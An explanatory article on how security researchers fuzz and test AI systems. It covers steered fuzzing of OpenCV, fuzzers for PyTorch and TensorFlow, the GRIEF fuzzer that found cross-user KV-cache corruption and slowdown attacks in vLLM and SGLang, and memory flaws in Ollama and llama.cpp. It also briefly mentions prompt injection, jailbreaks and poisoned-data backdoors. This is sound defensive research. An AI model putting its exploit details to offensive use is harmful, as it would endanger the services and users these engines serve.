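# How vulnerability research methods find failures in neural networks and AI systems

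## How security researchers find flaws, and how a trained network differs from a program

Vulnerability research is the part of computer security that looks for exploitable flaws in software and hardware, ideally before an attacker finds them. Over several decades, researchers have learned to bombard programs with malformed inputs, solve equations for the input that reaches a suspicious line of code, take compiled programs apart, and disturb chips while they run. Since the mid-2010s, they have applied the same methods to neural networks, the trained systems behind image recognition and chatbots, and to the ordinary software around them. Some methods carried over almost unchanged, but others were harder to apply because a network's behaviour comes from training on data and not from code that someone wrote.

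A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a system break a rule it should keep, and an exploit is an input or procedure that uses such a flaw. The rule can be unwritten. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require only a condition or behaviour that allows the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program keeps the public catalogue of known flaws and gives each one a CVE ID, so that vendors, researchers and users know they are discussing the same flaw.

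### The working cycle

A project usually starts with a map of the attack surface, meaning all the places where an outsider can influence the system, and a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. *Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017), a search for bugs in machine-learning software, assumes an attacker who has the source code and controls some of the program's inputs but cannot stop honest users from adding theirs. This attacker wants wrong outputs that nobody notices, and has little interest in taking over the machine. That goal changes the search, because an input that only crashes the program does not achieve it.

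Suppose the map turns up the following function, adapted from an example in MITRE's *CWE-121* (2006), an entry in a public catalogue of weakness types:

```c
void handle(char *msg) {
    char buf[256];
    if (msg[0] == 'A') {
        strcpy(buf, msg);
    }
}
```

The function sets aside 256 bytes and then, for messages that begin with the letter A, copies in the whole message without checking its length. A message longer than 256 bytes runs past the end of the buffer into neighbouring memory, which is a buffer overflow. CVE Find's *CWE-121 Detail* (2006) singles out the stored return address nearby, the place in memory where the program will continue once the function ends. Anyone who overwrites that address can choose where the program goes next. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI call buffer overflows "unforgivable defects" in CISA's *Secure by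 Design Alert* (2025), because the industry has had effective remedies for twenty years.

One way to find the flaw is fuzzing, which means running a system on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. The fuzzer takes a seed, such as the message "hello", alters it, runs the function and repeats. A random first byte is an A only once in 256 tries on average, but a modern fuzzer records which branches of the code each input reaches (its coverage). It keeps the first input that gets past the `if` and continues altering that one until a variant is too long for the buffer. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the name to a 1990 program that produced streams of random characters. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, has helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects, according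 to *SoK*, a review of hardware fuzzing (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

Symbolic execution replaces the concrete input with unknowns, collects the conditions that lead to each point in the program, and passes them to a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy them all. In an example from *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025), a program doubles x and takes a branch if the result is 12, and the solver returns x = 6. For the function above, the conditions would be that the string starts with A and has at least 256 characters, since the zero byte that ends it also needs room. The drawback is that each branch can double the number of paths, so n branches give up to 2ⁿ paths.

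Researchers use reverse engineering to work out how a finished system works when they don't have its source code. A researcher using a disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, would see a fixed block of 256 bytes and a copy with no length check before it. Fault injection disturbs the system while it runs, without changing the input, for example by briefly lowering a chip's voltage or flipping a bit in memory. A tester might do this while a device compares passwords, to see whether it accepts the wrong one.

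Every method that runs the system needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether an output counts as a failure. Early fuzzers used the simplest rule, which was to count a crash as a failure. But a message one byte too long may damage nothing important and leave the program running, so testers compile in sanitizers, extra checks that report an illegal memory access as soon as it happens. To find semantic errors, testers can compare two programs that should agree and investigate any difference. Finding failures in hardware is harder because a faulty chip design rarely crashes the simulator that runs it. Abarajithan and colleagues, who examined 52 hardware fuzzers, conclude that designers must define every class of failure in the oracle beforehand: "Anything not checked remains invisible." In this respect, neural networks are more like chip designs than like C programs.

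When the oracle reports a failure, the researcher reruns the input to see whether the failure repeats, removes the parts of the input that aren't needed to cause it, and identifies duplicates. The researcher then looks for the root cause, which may be far from the symptom. Manès and colleagues describe an overflow that corrupts the heap, a region of memory that many parts of a program share, but crashes the program only later, when unrelated code requests memory. They also describe RETracer, a tool that follows a bad pointer back to the function that produced it. RETracer traced millions of Internet Explorer crashes to one bug. The usual method, which compares the chain of function calls at the moment of the crash, had split them into many groups.

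A failure's severity depends largely on how likely it is that someone could turn it into a working exploit. Microsoft's tool !exploitable rates a crash on an illegal instruction as exploitable, on the assumption that an attacker steered the program there. It rates a division by zero as probably harmless. Ranking matters more as the number of reports grows. In April 2026, the US standards agency NIST stopped trying to fully analyse every catalogued flaw and now puts the most dangerous first; submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026).

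The researcher then reports the flaw to the supplier, often under an embargo that allows time for a fix before publication. In the example, the fix is one added line that rejects messages longer than the buffer. Retesting means running the failing input again, along with everything that worked before. Without it, an incomplete fix can go unnoticed, and under the CVE Program's rules the remaining insecurity may count as a new vulnerability.

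### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula whose constants come from training. Its smallest part, a unit or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products together with one more number, and passes the sum through a simple function. One of the commonest choices for that function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. With ReLU, a unit has the form that Kissner (2019), in *Hacking Neural Networks*, sets out for security readers:

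f(x) = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The numbers w are the weights, and b is the bias (people often say "weights" for both). A unit's value on a given input is its activation. A unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 has an activation of 5.5 on the inputs 3 and 1. On the inputs 1 and 3, the sum is −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero. Units side by side form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for each kind of object that a photograph might show.

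Training starts from weights that do nothing useful and a collection of examples with their right answers. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from those answers, say as the average squared difference. The gradient of the loss records how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. An algorithm called backpropagation computes it from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus. Every weight then takes a small step downhill:

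θ(new) = θ(old) − α∇C(θ(old))

θ stands for all the weights and biases, C for the average loss over the examples, and α for the size of the step. Training repeats this step until the loss stops falling, which may happen at a good solution or only at a local minimum. Carrying the calculation back one stage further, to the input, shows which small change to the input would move the output fastest, which is at least as useful to attackers as to engineers.

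Kissner also builds a three-unit network by hand. Its output is 1 for one chosen input value and falls to 0 on either side. Each weight has a purpose that can be stated in a sentence, and a wrong weight would be a mistake in the ordinary sense. Trained networks are generally different, because training sets their weights to fit the data and nobody chooses any particular weight for a reason.

A language model is a network of this kind that works on text. The network can only do arithmetic, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. The network looks up a list of learned values for each token and computes with those. It outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The surrounding software uses the scores to pick a token, adds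 it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

### One request through a deployed system

When a customer asks a shop's support assistant about a late parcel, the application, which is ordinary web software, combines the message with the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far, perhaps a page of the returns policy, and descriptions of the tools that the model may call. *Threat Modeling for AI*, a paper from Intel (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), counts all of these as parts of the input. An attacker can pose as a customer and type anything. He can also edit a document or tool description that the application will later include, which allows prompt injection, where text in the data works as an instruction. The application can also have the same flaws as any website, such as careless session handling that shows one customer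 another's conversation.

Next, the tokenizer parses text from strangers, and fuzzers commonly find crashes in parsers. The token numbers then go to the inference engine, which loads the trained model and uses it to answer requests. The engine reserves memory, groups requests from many customers and starts the arithmetic. An attacker can reach it through requests it handles badly or through the model file. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* mentions files in Python's pickle format that run an attacker's code when the engine loads them.

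An attacker can change a network's weights by replacing the file that stores them or by adding examples to the training data. Replacing the file gives direct control of the weights, while even complete control of the training data gives only some influence over the resulting model, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out. During computation, the weights and activations are held in the memory of the hardware, usually graphics processors. Someone who shares the machine may be able to recover traces of other users' work or flip stored bits.

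Finally, the system converts the new tokens back into text and returns it to the application. The text may be a reply to the customer or a call to a tool that issues a refund. If it triggers a refund, whoever influenced the input has also influenced the shop's accounts. If the application also returns confidence scores, they can help an attacker fool or copy the model.

### Bugs in the code and faults in what was learned

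People wrote the application, the tokenizer and the engine, and any of them can contain implementation bugs, where the code does not do what its programmers intended. Such a bug can go unnoticed in the mathematics. Stevens and colleagues point out that if the code for the loss keeps returning "not a number", the value computers use for undefined results, training can run forever without changing the model. A learned fault can occur even when the engine works as intended and does every multiplication correctly. For example, the assistant may promise a refund that the shop does not give.

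A bug in the code around a model and a flaw in its trained weights can look the same from outside. Stevens and colleagues used a fuzzer to alter a photograph until OpenCV, a widely used vision library, no longer found the face in it, although people could still see it plainly. The cause was a bug in the code that renders image files, which gave the face detector a different picture from the one people saw. The result still looked like an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gets it wrong. Running the same file and weights through a second, independently written image decoder and engine can help separate the two cases. If the failure disappears, the code is the more likely cause, and if it stays, the weights are. The test is not conclusive, because engines round numbers differently, and rounding alone can change the answer for an input close to the border between two answers.

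Whether a learned fault should get a CVE ID is in dispute. NVIDIA, which sells both conventional software and trained models, argues that it generally should not. It compares such faults to SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles database commands through a web form. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed the commands on. On this view, a CVE entry for a model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs would give users no useful information, because all models are vulnerable to them. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, because the damage is then in one identifiable file.

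The practical half of this argument is strong, since a catalogue entry that nobody can act on is useless. The conceptual half seems weaker. NVIDIA argues that the model is not at fault because it "applies its parameters as trained", but that would be true of any output, so by this standard no model could ever be at fault. Unlike a database, which can be checked against its design, a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is following a process that nobody designed.

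The CVE Program's rules leave unclear whether a learned fault counts as a vulnerability. They forbid deciding on the type of technology alone, including artificial intelligence, and their definition covers behaviours that violate an implicit policy, which is broad enough to include a learned fault. But they generally exclude bypasses of "inherently imperfect detection", which would seem to rule out many jailbreaks (inputs that get a language model to produce what its safety training should prevent). They also count vulnerabilities by whether each can be fixed independently, and it is hard to say what that would mean for two wrong answers from the same weights. A working group that reported to the CVE Board on a draft playbook took a position close to NVIDIA's, that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

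### Four assumptions

Security tools were developed for written programs and rely on four properties, all of which the C function has. Its failure is recognisable because it produces a crash or a sanitizer report. Its behaviour divides into discrete paths, depending on whether the message starts with an A. The fault has a specific location, the line with `strcpy`. The repair is local, because a length check on that line doesn't affect messages that fit.

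These assumptions hold imperfectly for ordinary software, as the heap overflow and the silent chip bugs show, and all four fail for a learned component. Failures are hard to recognise because people train a network to find faces when they cannot write down a rule for what a face looks like, and without that rule they have nothing to check an output against. Discrete paths are little help. A typical image classifier runs practically the same instructions for every picture, and treating each of its n ReLU units as a branch gives up to 2ⁿ combinations with no sign of which ones are dangerous. The fault usually has no location, since a wrong answer comes from many weights acting together, none of which is a mistake by itself. The repair is not local either. As Lohn and Hoffman (2022) observe in *Securing AI*, there is rarely a single programming error to correct, because data shaped the model.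 Retraining to remove one wrong answer also changes weights that the right answers depend on.

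## Fuzzing the code that trains and runs models

An ordinary fuzzer detects crashes, so it misses wrong predictions, which don't crash the program. In 2017, Stevens and colleagues addressed this with a technique they called steered fuzzing. They edited the program under test so that a wrong prediction would crash it, then ran an unmodified copy of American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer.

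### Turning a wrong answer into a crash

Stevens and colleagues mainly targeted OpenCV, the vision library whose face detector they eventually defeated with an altered photograph. The seed showed a person from the shoulders up, and OpenCV found the face in it. Many of AFL's variants crashed the image parser, and the team collected 3,197 images that did so. These crashes are real bugs, but they stop the program before it looks for a face, so the team first had to hide them from the fuzzer. When a program touches memory it isn't allowed to use, the operating system sends it a signal, and programmers can write code called a handler that runs when the signal arrives. Stevens and colleagues put a handler around the parsing code that ended the program normally, so AFL recorded no crash.

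After the parsing stage they let crashes through again and added a deliberate one. In outline, the extra code was:

```c
if (number_of_faces == 0) {
    write_to_invalid_address();
}
```

From then on, a crash meant that the parser had accepted the file and the detector had found no face. After 10.1 million alterations, AFL produced a photograph in which OpenCV detected no face, although Google Photos displayed the person clearly. The search succeeded in all five trials.

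Somebody still has to interpret such a crash, because millions of random alterations can easily ruin a picture, and then "no face" is the right answer. In this case the face was intact and the fault was in OpenCV's image decoder, so the attack did not depend on anything the detector had learned, and it worked on the first attempt. Checking every file with a second image library first stopped all but 7 of the 3,197 crashing images, but this image got through because it was a correctly formatted JPEG.

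The inserted check can test any condition that someone can write in code. In Malheur, a tool that sorts malware reports into groups, Stevens and colleagues made the program crash on any stray write that landed inside the feature matrix, the table of numbers that describes all the samples. A single damaged archive file could overwrite the rows for samples that other people had submitted, whereas an adversarial example changes only the attacker's own input. For the demonstration, they turned off address randomisation, a standard defence that a real attacker would have to defeat. They also added a check for rounding errors large enough to move a sample into a different group, but the fuzzer found none.

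The project found seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur, one in libarchive (which Malheur uses to unpack files) and one in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python. It found the scikit-learn bug by reading the source, because AFL did not work with Python. Six of the seven were exploitable. Three bugs that allowed an attacker to run code or crash the program received CVE IDs (CVE-2016-1516 and CVE-2016-1517 in OpenCV, and CVE-2016-1541 in libarchive). The bugs that only led to wrong predictions or groupings received none, and maintainers marked many of them WONTFIX. That seems the wrong priority for a face detector in a security camera, because an operator will notice a crash but not a missed face.

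### PyTorch and TensorFlow

Most neural networks run on a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, each of which provides more than a thousand functions for the arithmetic. Most of these functions work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. A colour photograph, for instance, is a tensor of height by width by three colour channels. Random bytes make poor tests because a function rejects almost all malformed input, and it is often hard to tell from outside the function what input it accepts.

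*Free Lunch for Testing* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Conv2d, the PyTorch function that slides a small filter across an image. Its definition sets the stride (how far the filter moves each time) to 1 by default, which suggests a whole number, but a pair of numbers is also valid. The padding argument accepts a number, a pair, or the words "valid" and "same". Python does not require programmers to declare these options, so a fuzzer cannot learn them from the definition. Some constraints also involve several arguments at once. *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the paper on a fuzzer called FuzzGPT, gives the example of PyTorch's Fold, which reassembles an image from overlapping patches. The last dimension of its input must equal the number of positions where a patch fits. If the patches are 2 by 2, the image is 4 by 5 and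 the patches move one step at a time, that number is 3 × 4 = 12. If the last dimension is 11 or 13, the input fails a check and produces an error message, and the code after the check never runs.

Early tools avoided the problem by running complete models, which are valid by construction. According to Wei and colleagues, CRADLE ran 30 existing models through Keras, an interface that can run on different low-level libraries, and compared the final outputs across libraries. But those models used only 59 of TensorFlow's functions, and rounding errors accumulated across layers until they were hard to tell from bugs.

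FreeFuzz, the tool Wei and colleagues built, tests one function at a time. It runs the examples in the documentation, the developers' own tests and 202 public models, and records every argument each function receives. These recordings gave it valid starting points for 1,158 of 2,530 functions. It then alters the recorded arguments, sometimes substituting a value that a similar function received under the same argument name.

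A fuzzer also needs an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, but nobody has written down the right answer for a random tensor. FreeFuzz uses differential testing, which compares the results of implementations that should agree. Libraries have separate code for each operation on the processor (CPU) and the graphics processor (GPU), so FreeFuzz runs each call on the CPU, on the GPU, and on the GPU with Nvidia's CuDNN library. It also checks speed, because arithmetic on less precise numbers should be faster. A function that takes longer with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones probably has a performance bug.

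*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reports a bug in PyTorch's clamp function, which forces values into a given range. The CPU version left −0 unchanged when it should have returned 0. Computers store these as two different values but treat them as equal, so comparing clamp's CPU and GPU outputs directly does not reveal the bug. The paper's fuzzer, TitanFuzz, made the difference detectable by generating a program that then divided 1 by the output, which gave minus infinity on the CPU and plus infinity on the GPU.

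A disagreement does not show which implementation is wrong (here it was the CPU's), and if both contain the same error, the comparison misses it. Correct implementations also differ slightly, because they add numbers in different orders and round at different points. Testers have to allow for these floating-point differences, so a bug that changes the output by less than the tolerance can go unnoticed. The same differences can also invalidate mathematical proofs about a network.

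Even so, successive fuzzers found more bugs. FreeFuzz led to 49 bug reports in PyTorch and TensorFlow, of which developers confirmed 38 as previously unknown and had fixed 21 when the paper appeared. TitanFuzz used language models to write the test programs. The models had trained on so much public PyTorch and TensorFlow code that their programs usually met the libraries' unwritten constraints. TitanFuzz found 65 bugs, 41 of them confirmed as new, but its programs resembled ordinary code, which mostly exercises what users have already exercised. FuzzGPT gave language models programs that had triggered bugs in the past and had them produce similar ones. It found 76 bugs, 49 of them confirmed as new, including 11 that were high priority or security vulnerabilities.

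Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Fix Is My Exploit*, found 37 more bugs with a fuzzer called DFUZZ, 10 in PyTorch and 27 in TensorFlow. Of these, 24 already existed in the versions that TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT had tested. DFUZZ bases its tests on the libraries' own input checks. For example, PyTorch's in-place absolute-value function rejects complex numbers. The check exists because complex numbers cause trouble in that function, and they may cause trouble in others too. DFUZZ uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to turn each check into a general condition such as "the tensor is complex", and then tries that condition on other functions that accept a tensor. One of them, torch.all, had no such check and gave different answers on the CPU and the GPU. PyTorch's developers made that bug a high priority.

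All 132 of DFUZZ's conditions came from PyTorch, yet most of the bugs were in TensorFlow. Earlier fuzzers had tested the same functions, but without the unusual arguments. A fuzzer can therefore reach many functions and still miss many of the bugs inside them.

The security significance of these numbers is less clear. We can't use them to rank the fuzzers, because each team tested different versions of the code and later teams searched code that earlier teams had helped to clean up. Developers had fixed 8 of the 37 bugs DFUZZ found and reproduced another 19. Of the 37, 28 are crashes, which Zhang and colleagues call critical. But someone who can pass any tensor to torch.all is usually running their own program and can crash only that program. Such a bug becomes a vulnerability when a service passes values from untrusted users to the function.

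### Engines that serve many people at once

Inference engines accept input from untrusted users. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 929 user-reported bugs in five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. Some bugs had more than one symptom, and 603 of the 932 symptoms were crashes. The other 35% included wrong output, failed features, slowness and hangs.

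The share of failures that aren't crashes is probably higher among those that matter to a security tester. Of the 603 crashes, 240 happened while people were installing an engine or converting a model, often for mundane reasons such as a missing file. Once an engine was loading and serving models, 301 of 664 symptoms (45%) were something other than a crash. Liu and colleagues found only 12 silent errors, but their collection contains only problems that somebody noticed and reported, so silent errors may be more common than that count suggests.

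Liu and colleagues studied 102 bugs that produced wrong text and found five warning signs: garbled characters, meaningless sentences, abnormal length, endless repetition, and answers that varied even with all randomness switched off. A program can check for most of these. However, these signs don't reveal a fluent but false answer unless the tester has another answer to compare it with.

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer that tests the parts of a serving engine that many users share. As a language model reads a text, the engine stores intermediate results for each token in a memory area called the KV cache, so that it does not have to compute them again for every new token. If two requests begin with the same text, the engine may let them share the stored results. It also processes requests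 in batches. Some engines can switch between LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt one base model to different tasks. When these features work correctly, a person's answer doesn't depend on who else is using the server.

Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary customer. He can choose the content and timing of his requests and cancel them, but he cannot choose his victim or see inside the server. Every request is valid, so a fuzzer that tests requests one by one will find nothing.

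GRIEF's input is a pattern of traffic called a trace, which lists events and their times. For example, a trace might send request A, then 5 milliseconds later send request B with the same opening, then cancel A after another 3 milliseconds. Each request has one label that identifies the request, so that a later event can cancel it, and another that identifies the prompt's text, so that GRIEF can send the same text again alongside different requests. If the answer changes while the text stays the same, the cause must be in how the model is served.

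GRIEF alters traces in three ways. Timing mutations shift when events occur, changing which requests share a batch or arrive while the engine is clearing its cache. Event mutations add, remove or change events such as sending, cancelling, disconnecting and waiting. Splicing joins pieces of several traces. GRIEF can also use measurements from the server to guide a splice, so that one trace fills the cache just before another puts it under pressure. It keeps traces that produce anomalies or heavy load, as a conventional fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code.

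After each trace, behavioural oracles check for externally visible failures, such as timeouts, long delays or corrupted output. Such a failure only marks the trace as suspicious, because a busy server is sometimes slow without having a bug. Relational oracles compare answers to the same prompt across runs. Structural oracles track the cache itself and can detect, for instance, that one adapter has reused a memory block belonging to another, even before any answer has changed. GRIEF reports a structural anomaly only if it recurs in at least two thirds of the repeat runs.

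The relational comparison has to deal with the fact that a correct engine can also give different answers to the same prompt. Even when the engine always picks the most likely token, rounding differs with the size of the batch, and a tiny difference can tip the choice between two tokens that are almost equally likely. From that point on, the texts diverge. GRIEF therefore replays the suspect trace under controlled conditions and finds the first position where the new answer departs from the old one. It then looks at the probabilities from the replay and computes

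Δ = log p(replayed token) − log p(original token)

If the original token is among the N most likely candidates and Δ is smaller than a tolerance ε, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near-tie. Otherwise it reports a fault.

Suppose, for illustration, that N is 5 and ε is 0.1. The original answer continued with "then", but the replay continues with "so". If the replay gives "so" a probability of 0.42 and "then" 0.40, Δ is log(0.42/0.40), or about 0.05. The two words were nearly tied, so GRIEF drops the case. If the replay gives "so" 0.90 and "then" only 0.0009, Δ is log(1000), or about 6.9. Rounding cannot plausibly explain why the first run chose a word a thousand times less likely, so something must have disturbed the computation.

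The rule errs toward missing bugs rather than raising false alarms. Corruption just strong enough to tip near-ties will pass as rounding. An engine that makes the same mistake every time will also pass, because the replay matches the original run. Liu and colleagues describe such a bug in vLLM, an error in the calculation that encodes each word's position in the text. Users found it because vLLM's output differed from the original model's. This comparison is also differential testing, but between two separate pieces of software.

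### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, another widely used engine. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has only half a billion parameters, because a small model runs quickly and allows more tests. A model this small also leaves a fast processor with plenty of spare capacity, so overload is unlikely to explain the failures.

The paper's text gives 15 potential vulnerabilities, but its table of findings adds up to 13: seven cases of corrupted state, four of degraded performance and two crashes or hangs. The counts by engine, eight in vLLM and five in SGLang, also add up to 13. A University of Maryland article by Brachfeld (2026), *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, gives 16 vulnerabilities, and four CVE IDs instead of two. Every count includes ten that the engines' developers confirmed, so ten is the safest figure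 to use.

The most worrying of the confirmed bugs is an error in reusing the KV cache, CVE-2026-7141, which lets one customer's request corrupt another's answer. To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues switched to a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and gave it school arithmetic problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a harmless request, and ten times alongside a request that triggered the bug. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. Alone, the model answered 87 every time. Alongside the trigger, it answered 63 every time, in fluent prose, because it left the friend's 24 out of the final sum. In another problem, the output began with a wrong answer, followed by a correct solution and text questioning why the two didn't match. Answers stayed stable alongside the harmless request.

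The attacker has little control over the damage. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the triggering text with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. So this is not prompt injection, and it does not copy the attacker's words into the victim's answer. Brachfeld reports a more serious failure, in which one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session in some cases. The experiments on CVE-2026-7141 do not show this, so the claim presumably rests on other findings. The arithmetic problems are illustrations and don't measure how often a busy server would return corrupted answers.

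In the performance test, eight clients used a vLLM server normally while an attacker repeated a single valid request, never more than one at a time. The clients' median wait for a first token rose from 12.1 milliseconds before the attack to 18.8 seconds during it. Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold slowdown, although these medians imply about 1,550-fold. Both figures understate the slowdown because they count only requests that received a reply. In 47 minutes under attack, 16 requests did, compared with 3,618 in the period before. The server reported no error and recovered as soon as the attacker stopped.

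The attacker's request gave the CPU so much extra work that the operating system kept pausing the engine's main loop, which every user's requests depend on. The graphics processor was idle during these pauses. Fairer scheduling inside the engine would not help, because the engine cannot schedule anything while it is paused.

The third case is a crash in SGLang, which GRIEF found in about two minutes. The trace has 53 events and combines a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, requests for the base model and two adapters together, and a burst of requests for one of the adapters. SGLang handles each of these conditions separately, but the combination makes the scheduler's list of active adapters stop matching the adapters in memory. Later, an internal check fails and the server stops. By then it has answered other requests normally, so there is no hint of the cause in the log.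 The saved trace contains the events that led to the crash, and replaying it crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds.

Two minutes and fewer than 200 attempts is very little for a fuzzer, which suggests that hardly anyone had looked for such bugs before. It is unclear how much the guided search contributes, because random heavy traffic might have found the same crash, and none of the study's three research questions compares GRIEF with a plain load test. It is also uncertain how badly these bugs would hurt a commercial service, since providers can separate their customers, limit request rates and restart stalled servers.

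### Old bug classes in new engines

GRIEF needed a new kind of input and new oracles, but many of the worst flaws in inference engines are kinds of mistakes that C programmers have made for decades. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, had one in the code that loads model files. Such a file begins with the size and position of each tensor, and Ollama used these values without checking them against the data. If the file declared a tensor larger than the data it contained, the server read past the end of its buffer and copied the memory there into the model it was building. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that an attacker could retrieve access keys, system prompts and other users' conversations this way, and that the flaw, CVE-2026-7482, probably affected more than 300,000 servers. It resembles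 the overflow in the C function that copied a message without checking its length, except that Ollama read too much instead of writing too much. Comparing two lengths fixes either flaw. Ollama is written in Go, which normally prevents such reads, but the loader used a package that turns the protection off.

SecWest's conference talk *AI Security at Scale* traces the same pattern through other engines: vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, TensorFlow Lite and ONNX. A model file can parse without errors because each field is valid on its own, even though the combination of fields is unsafe. Part of the problem is that people download models from strangers and think of them as data.

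In August 2026, at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, two researchers at the security company Cyera presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, the C++ engine inside Ollama and many other programs. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) lists their classes as use after free, integer overflow and out-of-bounds read. A use after free occurs when a program keeps using memory it has released, which may by then hold other data. llama.cpp's server gained this flaw with a new option that saves memory by unloading the model after a quiet period. A request could pass the check that the model was loaded and still be in preparation when the server unloaded it. The server then looked up words in a vocabulary it had already released.

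Tokarev and Itach found the use-after-free bugs by reading the code. They wrote out the normal sequence of steps, imagined two copies running at once, and shifted the timing of one until it freed memory the other was still using. AddressSanitizer, a standard tool for C and C++ programs, then confirmed the server bug. A fuzzer that sends one request at a time would be unlikely to trigger this overlap, though timed traces like GRIEF's might. With the server bug, the researchers got no further than steering a memory read, which worked in about one attempt in a hundred. In an Android app built on llama.cpp's sample code, they ran code of their choice.

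Repairs were slow. Tokarev and Itach sent their first report in July 2025, and they say the project closed several reports without a fix. Five of the ten flaws were still open in June 2026, so the two published their own patches. The maintainers of llama.cpp may describe these events differently. New flaws of the same type have kept appearing. On 26 November 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database added another, an out-of-bounds write in the part of llama.cpp that lets several machines share the work. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10, and an attacker needs no password. Anyone who can write to a server's memory may also be able to change the weights stored there.

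### A code bug that looks like a model's mistake

Security methods transfer better to the code that trains and runs models than to any other part of an AI system, because people wrote it. AddressSanitizer works on llama.cpp as it does on any C++ program, and programmers can usually fix a bug without changing what the model has learned. The main things researchers had to invent were ways to generate valid inputs and detect silent failures. To detect silent failures, they could nearly always compare results with those of a second run or a second implementation.

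Such a bug is hard to recognize. When the answer to the baby-clothes problem changes from 87 to 63, it looks like a mistake that a small model would make. Brachfeld notes that users who receive corrupted output often assume that the model is hallucinating, or making something up. Engineers could assume the same and retrain the model, which would change its weights without fixing the bug.

The controls that Zhao and colleagues used in their experiment can also help testers tell whether an error comes from the model or the engine running it. The tester runs the prompt alone on a fresh server, with randomness switched off, then repeats it in the traffic where the error appeared. If the answer is wrong only when other requests are present, the engine is almost certainly at fault. If it is also wrong when the prompt runs alone, the engine may still be at fault, so the tester next compares the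 result with a second engine's. Few people who test models for accuracy or safety do this routinely, so some of the errors they attribute to models may come from the serving software.

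## Fuzzing a trained network and measuring its coverage

Once testers have ruled out the engine, a wrong answer has to come from the weights, so the next step is to fuzz the network itself. Code coverage gives a fuzzer such as AFL little help here, because a network runs practically the same instructions for every input. The software has many branches, but *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) points out that most of them depend on the network's size and shape, which do not change between inputs.

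In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks, including digit readers, photo classifiers, self-driving models and malware detectors. Ten random test inputs executed all of the Python code for every network, and for most networks a single input was enough. A fuzzer guided by code coverage would therefore keep one or a few inputs, find no new coverage with any others, and continue searching without guidance.

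### Counting units instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed counting units. Their measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates above a threshold:

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

N is the set of units, T the set of test inputs, out(n, x) the activation of unit n on input x, and t the threshold. Activations in different layers can have very different ranges, so where necessary Pei and colleagues rescale each layer's activations to run from 0 at the lowest to 1 at the highest.

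Suppose a network has five units and the threshold is 0.5:

| Unit | Input A | Input B | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | yes |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | yes |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | no |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no |

Input A covers two of the five units, or 40%. Input B adds unit 3 and raises coverage to 60%. A third input that activates only units 1 and 2 adds no coverage, even if the network gets it wrong.

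Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would bring in unit 4 and raise coverage to 80% without any new tests. This sensitivity to the threshold is a weakness of the measure. Pei and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 images of handwritten digits in the MNIST test set covered only 58% to 84% of the units in three small networks. With a low threshold, coverage approaches 100% after only a few tests. Odena and Goodfellow cite an experiment in which 25 random digits covered nearly every unit. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that tests still find failures after coverage has reached 100%.

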